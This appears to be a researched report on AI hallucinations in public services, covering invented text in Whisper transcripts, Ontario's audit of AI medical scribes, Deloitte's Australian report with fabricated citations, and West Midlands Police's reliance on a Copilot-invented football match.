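Speech recognition software can also write down sentences that nobody spoke. OpenAI had promoted its Whisper model as having near "human level robustness and accuracy", according to Schellmann's (2024) Associated Press investigation of its use in hospitals. Schellmann had also worked on *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the problem.

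The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023. The speakers were answering interview questions or retelling stories such as Cinderella, and some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings twice and looked for passages that changed, since invented text tends to differ each time. They then checked the suspicious transcripts by hand.

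About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl on the first run, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash on the second. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they contained violence, made-up names or health problems, or false signs of authority such as web addresses.

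A rate of 1.4% sounds low, but the recordings averaged only ten seconds. A ten-minute consultation contains 60 pieces of that length. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of an invention, the chance of at least one in the consultation would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁶⁰ ≈ 57%

That figure is for Whisper as it was in early 2023. In December of that year, the researchers retested the 187 recordings in which Whisper had invented text, and it did so again in only 12. Speech recognition from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no text in any of the 187. The comparison favours Whisper's rivals, though, because the researchers had picked those recordings for Whisper's failures.

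Invented text was more common in transcripts of recordings with long pauses. Speakers with aphasia pause more, and 1.7% of their recordings had invented text in the transcript, compared with 1.2% of other speakers' recordings. Consultations also have many pauses, when the doctor is examining the patient or typing.

Newer studies test audio with no speech, so any text in the transcript is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result for Whisper large-v3, a later version of the model. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested the same version on a different collection of sounds in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer models from other developers and one that its researchers had trained to recognise when a signal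 was uncertain.

| Software | Audio | Recordings that produced invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, spring 2023 | Interviews | 1.4% |
| Whisper large-v3, 2025 study | No speech | 40.3% |
| Whisper large-v3, 2026 study | No speech | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 2026 study | No speech | 25.2% |
| Model trained to recognise uncertainty, 2026 study | No speech | 4.5% |

Only the first row comes from people talking, so the table doesn't show that Whisper got worse. The two results for large-v3 differ so much that the rate evidently depends heavily on which sounds are used. None of these rates applies directly to a consultation, but they show that the fault has persisted after the 2023 version and also occurs in other companies' models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that Whisper is still widely used and that developers train other models on its transcripts, which can pass the fault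 on.

The usual measure of speech recognition can hide it. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, a follow-up by much of the same team, criticise reliance on the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + I + D) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, I the number it inserted, D the number it dropped, and N the number the speaker said. If a service gets 20 unimportant words wrong in a 1,000-word consultation, its error rate is 2%. If a second service gets every word right but adds a ten-word sentence about a heart attack, its error rate is 1%, so a buyer comparing error rates would choose the second service.

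### What goes when the recording goes

*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a person was recounting their mother's death, and Whisper added a line about "my wife, whom I loved so much". The researchers found no pattern in when this happened, and advised users to check the audio if in doubt.

If the scribe's operator has deleted the audio, nobody can do that, nor can anyone run the audio through the software again, as Koenecke and colleagues did to find their examples. A saved transcript is only a partial substitute. Comparing the note with it would reveal the telephone examination, which the language model added after transcription, but not an invention by the speech recognition software, which would be in the transcript too.

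There is good reason to delete recordings, because they contain some of the most private conversations people have. In September 2024 a transcription tool that an Ontario hospital had not approved recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Keeping each recording until the patient has had a chance to read the note might be a reasonable compromise, although errors discovered years later could no longer be checked against the recording.

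### Ontario's two test consultations

That breach appears in the Auditor General of Ontario's special report *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026). Part of the audit examined how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had chosen 20 vendors of AI scribes. Doctors and other health professionals could buy from these vendors but did not have to.

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors sent back the notes their products had written, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations assessed them. All 20 of the vendors that Supply Ontario went on to approve had made at least one of three kinds of error:

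- Nine products invented information. Some notes referred the patient for therapy or ordered blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and the evaluators also found "no masses found" in notes of consultations where the subject never came up.
- Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen products missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

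In the audit, 17 of the 20 products missed details in at least one test, and six of those missed them in both. The text gives both figures, but a chart shows only the six, so a reader may see 6 of 20 instead of 17. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, 23 of the 40 notes had the gap (one note from each of 11 products and two from each of the other six). The audit's figure of 60% for wrong drugs is the share of products that made the mistake at least once, though it is easy to misread as the share of notes or prescriptions.

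Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any product would fail in a clinic. The test was also generous to vendors because Supply Ontario did not ask for live demonstrations. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Vendors had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but nobody watched the software produce them.

### Twenty points out of 530

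The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scored stage of the competition, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion.

The average approved vendor would have passed with no points at all for accuracy:

| Criterion | Maximum | Average approved vendor | The same vendor with zero for accuracy |
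|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 136 |
| Everything else | 351 | 257 | 257 |
| Total (371 needed) | 530 | 405 | 393 |

A vendor could have scored zero on accuracy, bias controls and every security criterion, and still reached 407 with perfect scores on the rest.

The auditor general recommended giving accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight in future purchases of AI systems, and setting minimum scores for these criteria. Supply Ontario rejected the added weight but accepted the minimum scores. It accepted the other four recommendations addressed to it, though for some it promised only to consider a change or study its feasibility.

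On the weights, Supply Ontario argued that the scored criteria should be read together with the mandatory requirements of an earlier stage. At that stage, however, vendors only had to declare that they met the requirements, one of which was that the product write comprehensive notes. Seventeen of the 20 approved products then left out key details.

Minimum scores will probably help more than heavier weights would have. If Supply Ontario had required 14 of the 20 accuracy points, the same 70% it required overall, a vendor with the average score of 12 would have failed.

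Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes, argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the press had focused on hallucinations when Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' own claims mattered more. Eleven of the 20 vendors had supplied no independent security audit. Journalists later found that one approved vendor had advertised with testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

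### What doctors and the minister said in reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said the errors arose while the province was reviewing the scribes, not "in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but the province ran the tests to predict how the products would behave in use, and it approved the ones that made the errors.

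Henry Li, an emergency doctor in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, made the better point to Glauser that the tests dated from 2024 and models have improved a great deal since then. The audit can't show how accurate the same products are now.

Fox and colleagues collected most of their notes more recently, in August 2026. They found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of 565 notes. One AI model proposed thousands of possible errors. The same model and one from another company then reviewed the more important ones, with instructions to reject any they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements, leaving 618 findings. Doctors who checked small random samples agreed with 32 of 33 findings. The scribes had no access to patients' records, which some clinics would supply. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented, the error rate was 24.8%.

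Those numbers depend heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues replaced the AI reviewer's strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes that contained an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A vendor that advertises a low error rate may have counted differently, so a buyer needs to know how the vendor counted errors.

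The doctors' main objection was that the audit ignored the last step, when the physician checks the note. Li said the physician remains responsible for verifying it, as with dictation. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared the scribe to a medical student whose notes a doctor would check and amend. Some doctors also try to prevent errors during the consultation by repeating key details aloud or spelling out drug names.

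The audit noted that OntarioMD, one of the organisations that had assessed the notes, had issued guidelines telling doctors to check them. But the products did not have to make doctors confirm that they had. The auditor general recommended such a confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to explore whether future contracts could include it. A tick box would record a doctor's claim to have read the note, but it wouldn't prove that the doctor had read it carefully.

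Evidence from real clinics shows how much work the review has to do. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The doctors rated 356 of their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit:

| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts |
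|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained invented information | 11.5% |
| Misused or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% |
| Contained an error that risked serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error that could have caused serious harm. The doctors were volunteers and judged severity for themselves, so the true number could be well above or below that. The study did not report how many errors remained in the notes after the doctors signed them.

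Doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data. They may still have read those notes carefully, because about two-thirds of the rated drafts raised no concerns and a careful reader would have left many of those alone. On average, one doctor changed 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. Style or specialty presumably explains some of that difference, but it seems unlikely that all the doctors read with the same care.

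### Time and burnout

The audit's findings on scribes also left out what doctors gain from them. Haque said his scribe let him look at his patients instead of his laptop and got him home half an hour earlier. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That is a large change for a month, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as the novelty of the tool.

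Estimates of the time saved vary widely. An NHS pilot at nine sites in London reported an average saving of 47 minutes a shift, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. A study of five American academic medical centres, which Glauser cites, found a saving of 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, pooled the evidence on documentation time and could not rule out that scribes save none. It found stronger evidence in a randomised trial of 238 doctors, in which two scribes each reduced the doctors' sense of workload.

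These benefits are a real argument for scribes, and a tired doctor writing notes from memory late in the evening makes mistakes too. But a doctor can save more time by reading the draft less carefully, and that would look like an improvement in a study that measures only time.

### What patients in England found

The auditor general cited England as having stricter rules, because NHS guidance from April 2025 tells health services to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. As with Annie, though, that registration is generally based on the manufacturer's own declaration. The 19 scribe suppliers in a registry NHS England published in January 2026 had also certified themselves, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026).

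Some scribes may not have to register. The Next Web reported that the medicines regulator had not classified scribes as medical devices, and that its guidance from August 2026 excludes products that only transcribe. How a vendor describes its product can therefore affect which rules apply.

The Next Web counted 27 AI scribes in use across the NHS in England, and described errors that patients reported to Healthwatch England, the national patient watchdog. One patient was told they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, when the test result read "null demyelination". One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. Another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

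Another note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Next Web argued that these errors were real sentences recorded slightly wrong, not hallucinations. That fits the demyelination case, but the Prozac instruction seems to have had no source in the consultation.

Healthwatch England began its research after patients told local branches that AI scribes were putting errors in their records. The polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 4,039 adults in April 2026 for the resulting report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Healthwatch England also invited people to share their experiences in a short online survey and received 44 stories.

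Several of the stories came from patients who noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and got it corrected, but staff described it as a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read the AI-generated notes in the NHS app and did not recognise them as what the patient had meant to say.

The 44 people chose to take part, and those with a bad experience had more reason to. There is also a bias in the other direction, because patients who never read their notes, or who trust them, don't know of any errors to report. The healthcare worker caught the wrong diagnosis partly through professional knowledge that most patients don't have. The stories show that these errors reach patients, but not how often, or which of the 27 products is worst. The poll was representative, but it asked about attitudes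 and did not test any notes.

The stories also cannshow that scribes are worse than doctors writing their own notes. Healthwatch England said this was unclear, and one person told it that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. In the comparisons that Fox and colleagues cite, the scribes tended to do worse. A vendor's own study found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. In another study, raters who did not know who had written each note scored notes from 11 scribes lower than notes from human note-takers on every measure of quality. That study used only five standard cases, and its human note-takers may have had more time than a busy doctor would.

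In the poll, 69% of people said they would be more comfortable with scribes if health professionals clearly committed to checking the notes. Healthwatch England wants services to tell patients about the scribe when they book and to say who to contact about an error. Among the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were unaware of any scribe. Many of their doctors may not have used one, but patients who didn't know their doctor had used one had little reason to check the note for drugs nobody had mentioned.

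## Australia: a consultancy report with invented sources

In August 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a report that cited books and articles that did not exist. The consultancy Deloitte had written it for about A$440,000. Such references are much easier to check than a clinic's note of a consultation whose recording has been deleted, because anyone can look them up.

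The report reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that gives unemployed people demerit points and automatically suspends their welfare payments if they miss appointments or other obligations. The department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether the system was working as intended. It had already begun pausing some of the most severe penalties because of faults in the system. Deloitte could not give an assurance that the system operated lawfully, according to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, a statement from ACOSS, Australia's national council of welfare organisations.

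### What the department checked before publication

On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, a departmental official emailed Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues". Nine were about broken links, most caused by a stray space in the web address, and three were about page numbers. The department planned to send its remaining feedback by the end of the next day. DEWR (2025) later released the email under freedom-of-information law.

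Somebody had evidently tried the links in the footnotes. This check could not expose the invented books and articles because their footnotes had no links, as is usual for printed works. The released emails contain no sign that anyone looked up a source before publication, although the department had the final report for about a month.

### How a specialist recognised an invented book

Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, exposed the errors. He identified more than a dozen fabrications attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times' *Deloitte AI debacle underscores need for government contract transparency* (2025). One was a book called *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university. Rudge had never heard of it, and it didn't sound like her field. Burton Crawford confirmed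 that she had written neither that book nor another that Deloitte had attributed to her.

A contract manager reading the same footnote would have seen a real professor, a real publisher, a recent date and exact page numbers. The manager wouldn't have heard of the book either, but that would have meant very little. Let f be the share of references that are invented, and k the share of real works in the field that the reader has heard of. The chance that an unfamiliar reference is invented is

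f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − k))

Suppose 5% of the references are invented. If a specialist knows 95% of the real works, an unfamiliar one has about a 51% chance of being invented. If a contract manager knows 2% of them, the chance is only about 5%, the same as for any other reference in the report. (These figures are made up, and no specialist knows a whole field that well, but the difference between the two readers is realistic.)

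### What Deloitte told the department

On 22 August a reporter from the Australian Financial Review asked the department about four of the cited works. The department asked Deloitte to provide an explanation and an assurance by the end of the day. That afternoon Deloitte sent the department a draft media statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". In a letter that evening, Deloitte said that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list, and did not mention AI.

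Five days later the reporter asked about the main text. Deloitte had quoted a "Justice Davis" as saying that "the burden rests on the decision-maker" to show that somebody owes a debt. It attributed the quotation to the Federal Court case over robodebt, an earlier scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients. The judge's name was Davies, and the quotation appeared nowhere in the court's orders. Deloitte had cited paragraphs 25 and 26, which the orders did not have, and a case number that belonged to an unrelated migration dispute. The orders were consent orders, which record an agreement between the two sides, so a lawyer who knew the case would not have expected them to contain pages of a judge's reasoning.

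Deloitte explained the cause in a letter to the government's central purchasing department on 2 September, and the Department of Finance (2025) later released the letter. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI tool, to shorten a summary of the robodebt case and to "complete and format citations". For the citations, they gave the software a list of sources and the draft citations.

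Asking a model to complete a citation is riskier than asking it to format one. If the draft lacks a page range, the model has to find it or make it up, and page ranges, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example, follow no pattern a model can learn. One web address in the footnotes also ran on into "dewr.gov.au+2". That resembles the source labels in ChatGPT's answers, so somebody may have pasted in text without reading it through.

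Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some of the errors. But in an apology dated 14 October, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). An anonymous source told the Australian Financial Review that an internal review had attributed the failure to human error and reached no conclusion about the misuse of AI, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the newspaper's article. Deloitte had already told the Department of Finance, however, that AI tools had produced the false citations. As in the London case, people failed to catch errors made by software.

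The letter to the Department of Finance contained another error. Deloitte wrote that it had told DEWR the cause of the false citations. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied on 8 September that "at no point" had Deloitte told her department that AI was responsible, and asked the firm to correct the record. In her letter, which DEWR (2025) also released, she noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

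### The revised report

Deloitte sent a revised report on 26 September, and the department published it a week later. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". But Deloitte had deleted a dozen references to nonexistent works attributed to Burton Crawford, according to RealKM's copy of the article, and had rewritten its summary of the robodebt case.

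The new version also disclosed the use of a "tool chain", a set of linked programs, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The department had approved and hosted it to help Deloitte analyse the penalty system's code. This disclosure did not explain the false references, though a reader could easily think it did. In its covering letter, Deloitte did not mention MyAssist or say that it had used AI on the citations.

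Deloitte returned the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 or about 22% of the total, as Rishniw had asked. The Department of Finance told senators that it had learned of the errors from the media, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a statement by the Australian Greens political party.

On 3 February 2026 the department replaced the second version with a third, "to address identified corrections", but did not say on its web page what the corrections were.

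### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department publicly agreed. But Rishniw had warned in her letter that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis.

There is a good case that the main finding stands. DEWR's *Statement of Assurance*, the shorter document that accompanied the report, lists academic literature as only one of the review's methods. Deloitte also evaluated the IT system, read the department's internal documents and interviewed its staff. Both versions of the report found poor documentation and undetected defects. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* says the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, had separately found that agencies unlawfully cancelled people's payments under the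 same framework.

The best argument on the other side came from Rudge, who observed that Deloitte had replaced single false references with several new ones. If a claim had rested on a particular source and the software had garbled its title, Deloitte would only have needed to correct the title. Having to find five or six sources instead suggests that the claim was written before anyone looked for support.

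Deloitte's letter of 22 August contains smaller examples. The original report cited a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams about lessons from the social security system. Deloitte proposed replacing it with a real article by Adams about the structure of the information commissioner's office and an article by different authors about regulation in general. The report also cited six passages, with page numbers, from Burton Crawford's nonexistent book on the welfare state. Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same co-written chapter and gave no page numbers.

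This is strong evidence that those claims were not based on the references, but the claims may still be true. A consultant may know something from years of work and add a footnote afterwards. That is still poor scholarship, and the department had paid for expert advice "underpinned by clear evidence".

Deloitte probably has the documents that would settle this. It said its staff gave the AI tools a complete list of sources along with the draft citations. If so, the list should show which real source, if any, lay behind each invented one, and the prompts and answers would show what the software changed. Deloitte also sent the department copies of both documents with every revision marked, under the subject line "Not for distribution". An outsider could use those copies to find each claim that lost its source and check whether any recommendation depended on it.

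The test differs from one finding to another:

| Finding | Evidence for it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The IT system has undetected defects | Code, internal documents and interviews | Have another team analyse the same code |
| The robodebt case limits how agencies can raise debts | A court record that Deloitte misquoted | Read the court's orders |
| Comparable countries automate penalties less than Australia | Published studies of those countries | Find a sound study for each country |

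The first finding looks the safest, although Deloitte used AI to help analyse the code, and outsiders can't see the code or the interviews. The last finding looks weaker. *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*, a news article about the review, reported that Australia ranked behind New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden in all six of Deloitte's categories. The department later checked the references and could not find an article Deloitte had cited on Sweden's welfare policies. The ranking may well be correct, but readers could not follow the evidence for Sweden.

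The dispute matters to people on welfare because critics of the penalties relied on the review, and invented sources make a report easier to dismiss. ACOSS cited the review when it called on the government to scrap the whole system. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week. The department said it was putting "necessary IT changes" in place, while advocates said it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

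### What a reference list signals and what a check costs

The final report had 141 footnotes, many with exact page numbers. Readers who don't open the sources see such a list as a sign of care. It used to be a fairly good sign, because a writer who gave a page number had usually held the book. Software can now produce a footnote in a second, whether or not the book exists, so readers can no longer judge the research by how the footnotes look.

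After the newspaper's questions, the department checked every reference itself. Its table for the final report has about 140 entries, and staff marked roughly a third of them "Review required". Many of the problems were minor, such as a wrong date or a misspelt name. But for about 20 entries, staff could not find the cited work or wrote that it did not exist, and several of those were not on the reporter's list.

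Looking up every reference before publication would have cost little. At two minutes per reference and A$150 an hour, checking all 140 would have taken less than five hours and cost about A$700, or 0.16% of what the department paid for the report. The time and hourly rate are guesses, but the cost would still be small if they were several times too low. The department could also have learned a lot from a sample. With 20 missing works among the 140 entries, a random sample of ten has about a 79% chance of including at least one, and a sample of twenty has about a 95% chance.

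A quick check can still miss errors. The department's staff marked the citation of an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney as accurate in both documents, although Deloitte listed it in the Monash University Law Review in one and in the UNSW Law Journal Forum in the other. At least one of those listings is probably wrong. The staff seem to have confirmed that the article existed without checking the rest of the citation.

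A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for, as with the legal research tools that attached real cases to false statements. Deloitte cited another article by Carney, under the wrong title, to support building the system from separate modules. The reporter pointed out that Carney's article argued against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that a modular system would make it easier to bring in human review. Correcting the title does not settle that disagreement, so somebody still has to read Carney's article.

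### Changes to Australian contract terms

The Australian government already had contract clauses for AI when Deloitte delivered its report. The Australian Government Solicitor described them in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* in April 2025, but they were for departments buying AI systems and other technology. Deloitte had worked under a separate arrangement for management consultants.

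The Department of Finance has since added AI terms to its templates for hiring consultants. A department must now choose whether to allow AI. If it does, the consultant must say in advance which AI systems it will use and how, use only those the department approves, check their output and keep detailed records. The government also planned clauses making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

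The duty to check output might not have helped much here, since Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the output. The duty to keep records looks more useful, because a department that can see the prompts and answers can find out whether a real source ever existed. The new terms would also have made the undisclosed use of MyAssist a clear breach of contract, but they don't require the department to look up references itself.

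It is unclear whether Deloitte faced any lasting penalty. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing, notes that the department's reports on consultancy contracts had recorded no breaches of the supplier code of conduct. But those reports cover only contracts worth at least A$2 million, so Deloitte's A$440,000 contract would not appear in them.

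### Invented sources in other government documents

On 22 November 2025, a month after Deloitte's apology in Australia, the local news outlet The Independent revealed false citations in a C$1.6 million report on health workers that Deloitte Canada had written for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte later admitted that the false citations resulted from the use of AI. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, noted that the nonexistent studies were attributed to real researchers, as in Australia. The province changed its contract templates ten days after the story appeared, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*.

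In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy after the news outlet News24 found that some of the academic articles in its reference list did not exist.

Deloitte was in trouble in Australia again in October 2026, this time over a report for the state of Western Australia on merging universities. Critics said the report had reference errors "bearing the hallmarks of AI", according to Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credited "internet sleuths" with finding errors and reported that the state government had demanded changes. According to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026), the report also contained wrong sums, and the state wanted money back. The new federal templates would not have covered this contract,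 because the buyer was a state.

An academic, journalists and members of the public found these errors, which none of the governments had caught before publication. Governments may catch other errors like these in drafts. A department that finds an invented book can send the draft back, and the public will probably never hear about it.

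## West Midlands Police: a football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, gave the city's Safety Advisory Group a report as part of its case for barring supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, from a football match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. The report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. The false reference came from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

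A Safety Advisory Group brings together the police, the council and other local bodies to advise on event safety. On 16 October, Birmingham's group advised against admitting any Maccabi supporters. The prime minister publicly called that the wrong decision, and the group reconsidered it on 24 October, according to Birmingham City Council's *Safety Advisory Group meetings regarding Aston Villa v Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2026). The police wrote the report that included the nonexistent match for this second meeting, and the ban stayed in place.

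### From a chatbot's answer to a police report

In British policing, a gold commander sets the strategy for an operation, a silver commander plans the tactics, and bronze commanders each run one part of it. In a letter to MPs, Craig Guildford (2026), then chief constable, described how the match passed through this structure. He wrote that the force's intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander received the results by email that day and noted them in the plan for the operation. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented them at the first gold meeting. Five weeks later the match appeared in the report for the Safety Advisory Group.

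The claim carried more authority each time someone passed it on, although nobody added any evidence for it. It started as a chatbot's answer, but the silver commander received it from an intelligence specialist, and the Safety Advisory Group received it from the police.

Repetition can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose a document is five times as likely to mention a match that took place as one that did not (an invented figure). If three authors each looked the match up separately, their documents would multiply the odds that it took place by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If two of them copied the third, the documents would multiply the odds by only 5. A reader who finds the match in an email, a plan and a report cannot tell which figure applies unless each document names its source.

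### Who could have checked it

Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the force's evidence at the Home Secretary's request. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that some material in the force's report had bypassed its intelligence structure. The bronze commander for intelligence, whose job was to collate and assess such material, took no part in preparing the report.

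| Who | What they relied on | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence manager | Copilot's answer | Either club's list of results |
| Silver commander | The manager's email | Asking for the source |
| Officers at the gold meeting | The manager's briefing | Asking how the match had passed off |
| Senior officers who approved the report | The silver commander's work | Sending it to the intelligence bronze commander |
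| Safety Advisory Group | The police | Asking for the Metropolitan Police's account |

The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". But the group did not challenge the police enough, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise policing. The group's trust in the police was reasonable up to a point, because a council committee cannot check what a police informant says. Football matches are public, though, so any member could have checked on a phone whether this one had taken place.

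The force also had a better answer than Copilot's. One of its football officers had searched the national system for football officers and found nothing about Maccabi playing in Britain. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told the Home Affairs Committee in January 2026 that Maccabi had played in Britain but the system held no reports of incidents. Because any notable trouble would have been recorded there, the empty result was evidence that earlier visits had gone fairly well. The officer treated it as missing information and searched Google instead.

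### What a fixture list or a phone call would have shown

The false match became public because somebody leaked the report. On 23 November, The Sunday Times reported that Dutch police disputed parts of it. The Spectator Australia credited Nick Timothy, an MP, with showing that the force appeared to have used AI.

On 1 December Lord Mann, who is the government's adviser on antisemitism and leads a Leeds United supporters' group, read the passage about West Ham to MPs. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he told them that West Ham had beaten the Greek club Olympiacos 1–0 on the day of the supposed match, and that he thought Maccabi had been playing a Ukrainian team. The Spectator Australia reported that the
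imaginary match was also a 1–0 win for West Ham. If so, both the date and the score may have come from the real match, with the wrong opponent attached.

A call to London's Metropolitan Police would have exposed the error just as quickly. Karen Bradley, the committee's chair, asked in the Commons why nobody had made that call, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026).

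Besides removing a false sentence, the call could have turned up information about Maccabi's real matches in England. Mann had attended the last of these, at Chelsea, along with about 3,000 of the club's supporters, and he expected the Metropolitan Police to have a report on it. Maccabi had also played at Stoke. Guildford confirmed that his force had asked neither the Metropolitan Police nor Staffordshire Police about those visits.

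### Three explanations in six weeks

Guildford gave evidence straight after Mann on 1 December and accepted that the match had never taken place. He blamed the error on "some social media scraping" and denied that it had come from an AI search.

On 6 January he told the committee, "We do not use AI." This time his explanation was that one officer had done one Google search after finding nothing in the football system. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara also said the force had not used AI.

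Someone else at the force had told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from Copilot and was "an AI hallucination". Guildford said he learned this on Friday 9 January. He admitted it the following Monday in a letter that Birmingham Live reproduced in *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full*.

The Google explanation was wrong about the source of the error, although the football officer had in fact used Google. The intelligence manager had used Copilot. An internal inquiry could easily have stopped once it found the Google search, because the search had taken place and was a believable source of the mistake.

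The committee concluded that Guildford had not deliberately misled it, because his staff had not told him about Copilot. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He'd had five weeks to find out since MPs first asked him about AI.

### Why the force could not explain its own sentence

If the report had named Copilot as the source of the match, Guildford could have answered the question in December. Because it did not, he depended on his staff's memory and honesty. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which would have given anyone who used it a reason to keep quiet.

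As with the false summary in London, the remedy depends on the cause. The claim about the match came from Copilot, so the force needed to look for other claims from the same tool. If it had come from social media, the force might only have needed to vet the accounts it follows.

Guildford's letter includes the date of the Copilot search but not the manager's question or Copilot's answer. So an outsider can't tell whether Copilot invented the match, repeated an error from a website, or gave an unclear answer that somebody misread. Saving the question, the answer and any links would have taken about a minute.

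Birmingham City Council also sent the committee transcripts of the group's meetings, with a warning that Microsoft Teams had generated them and nobody had checked them. The warning let the MPs judge how far to trust the transcripts.

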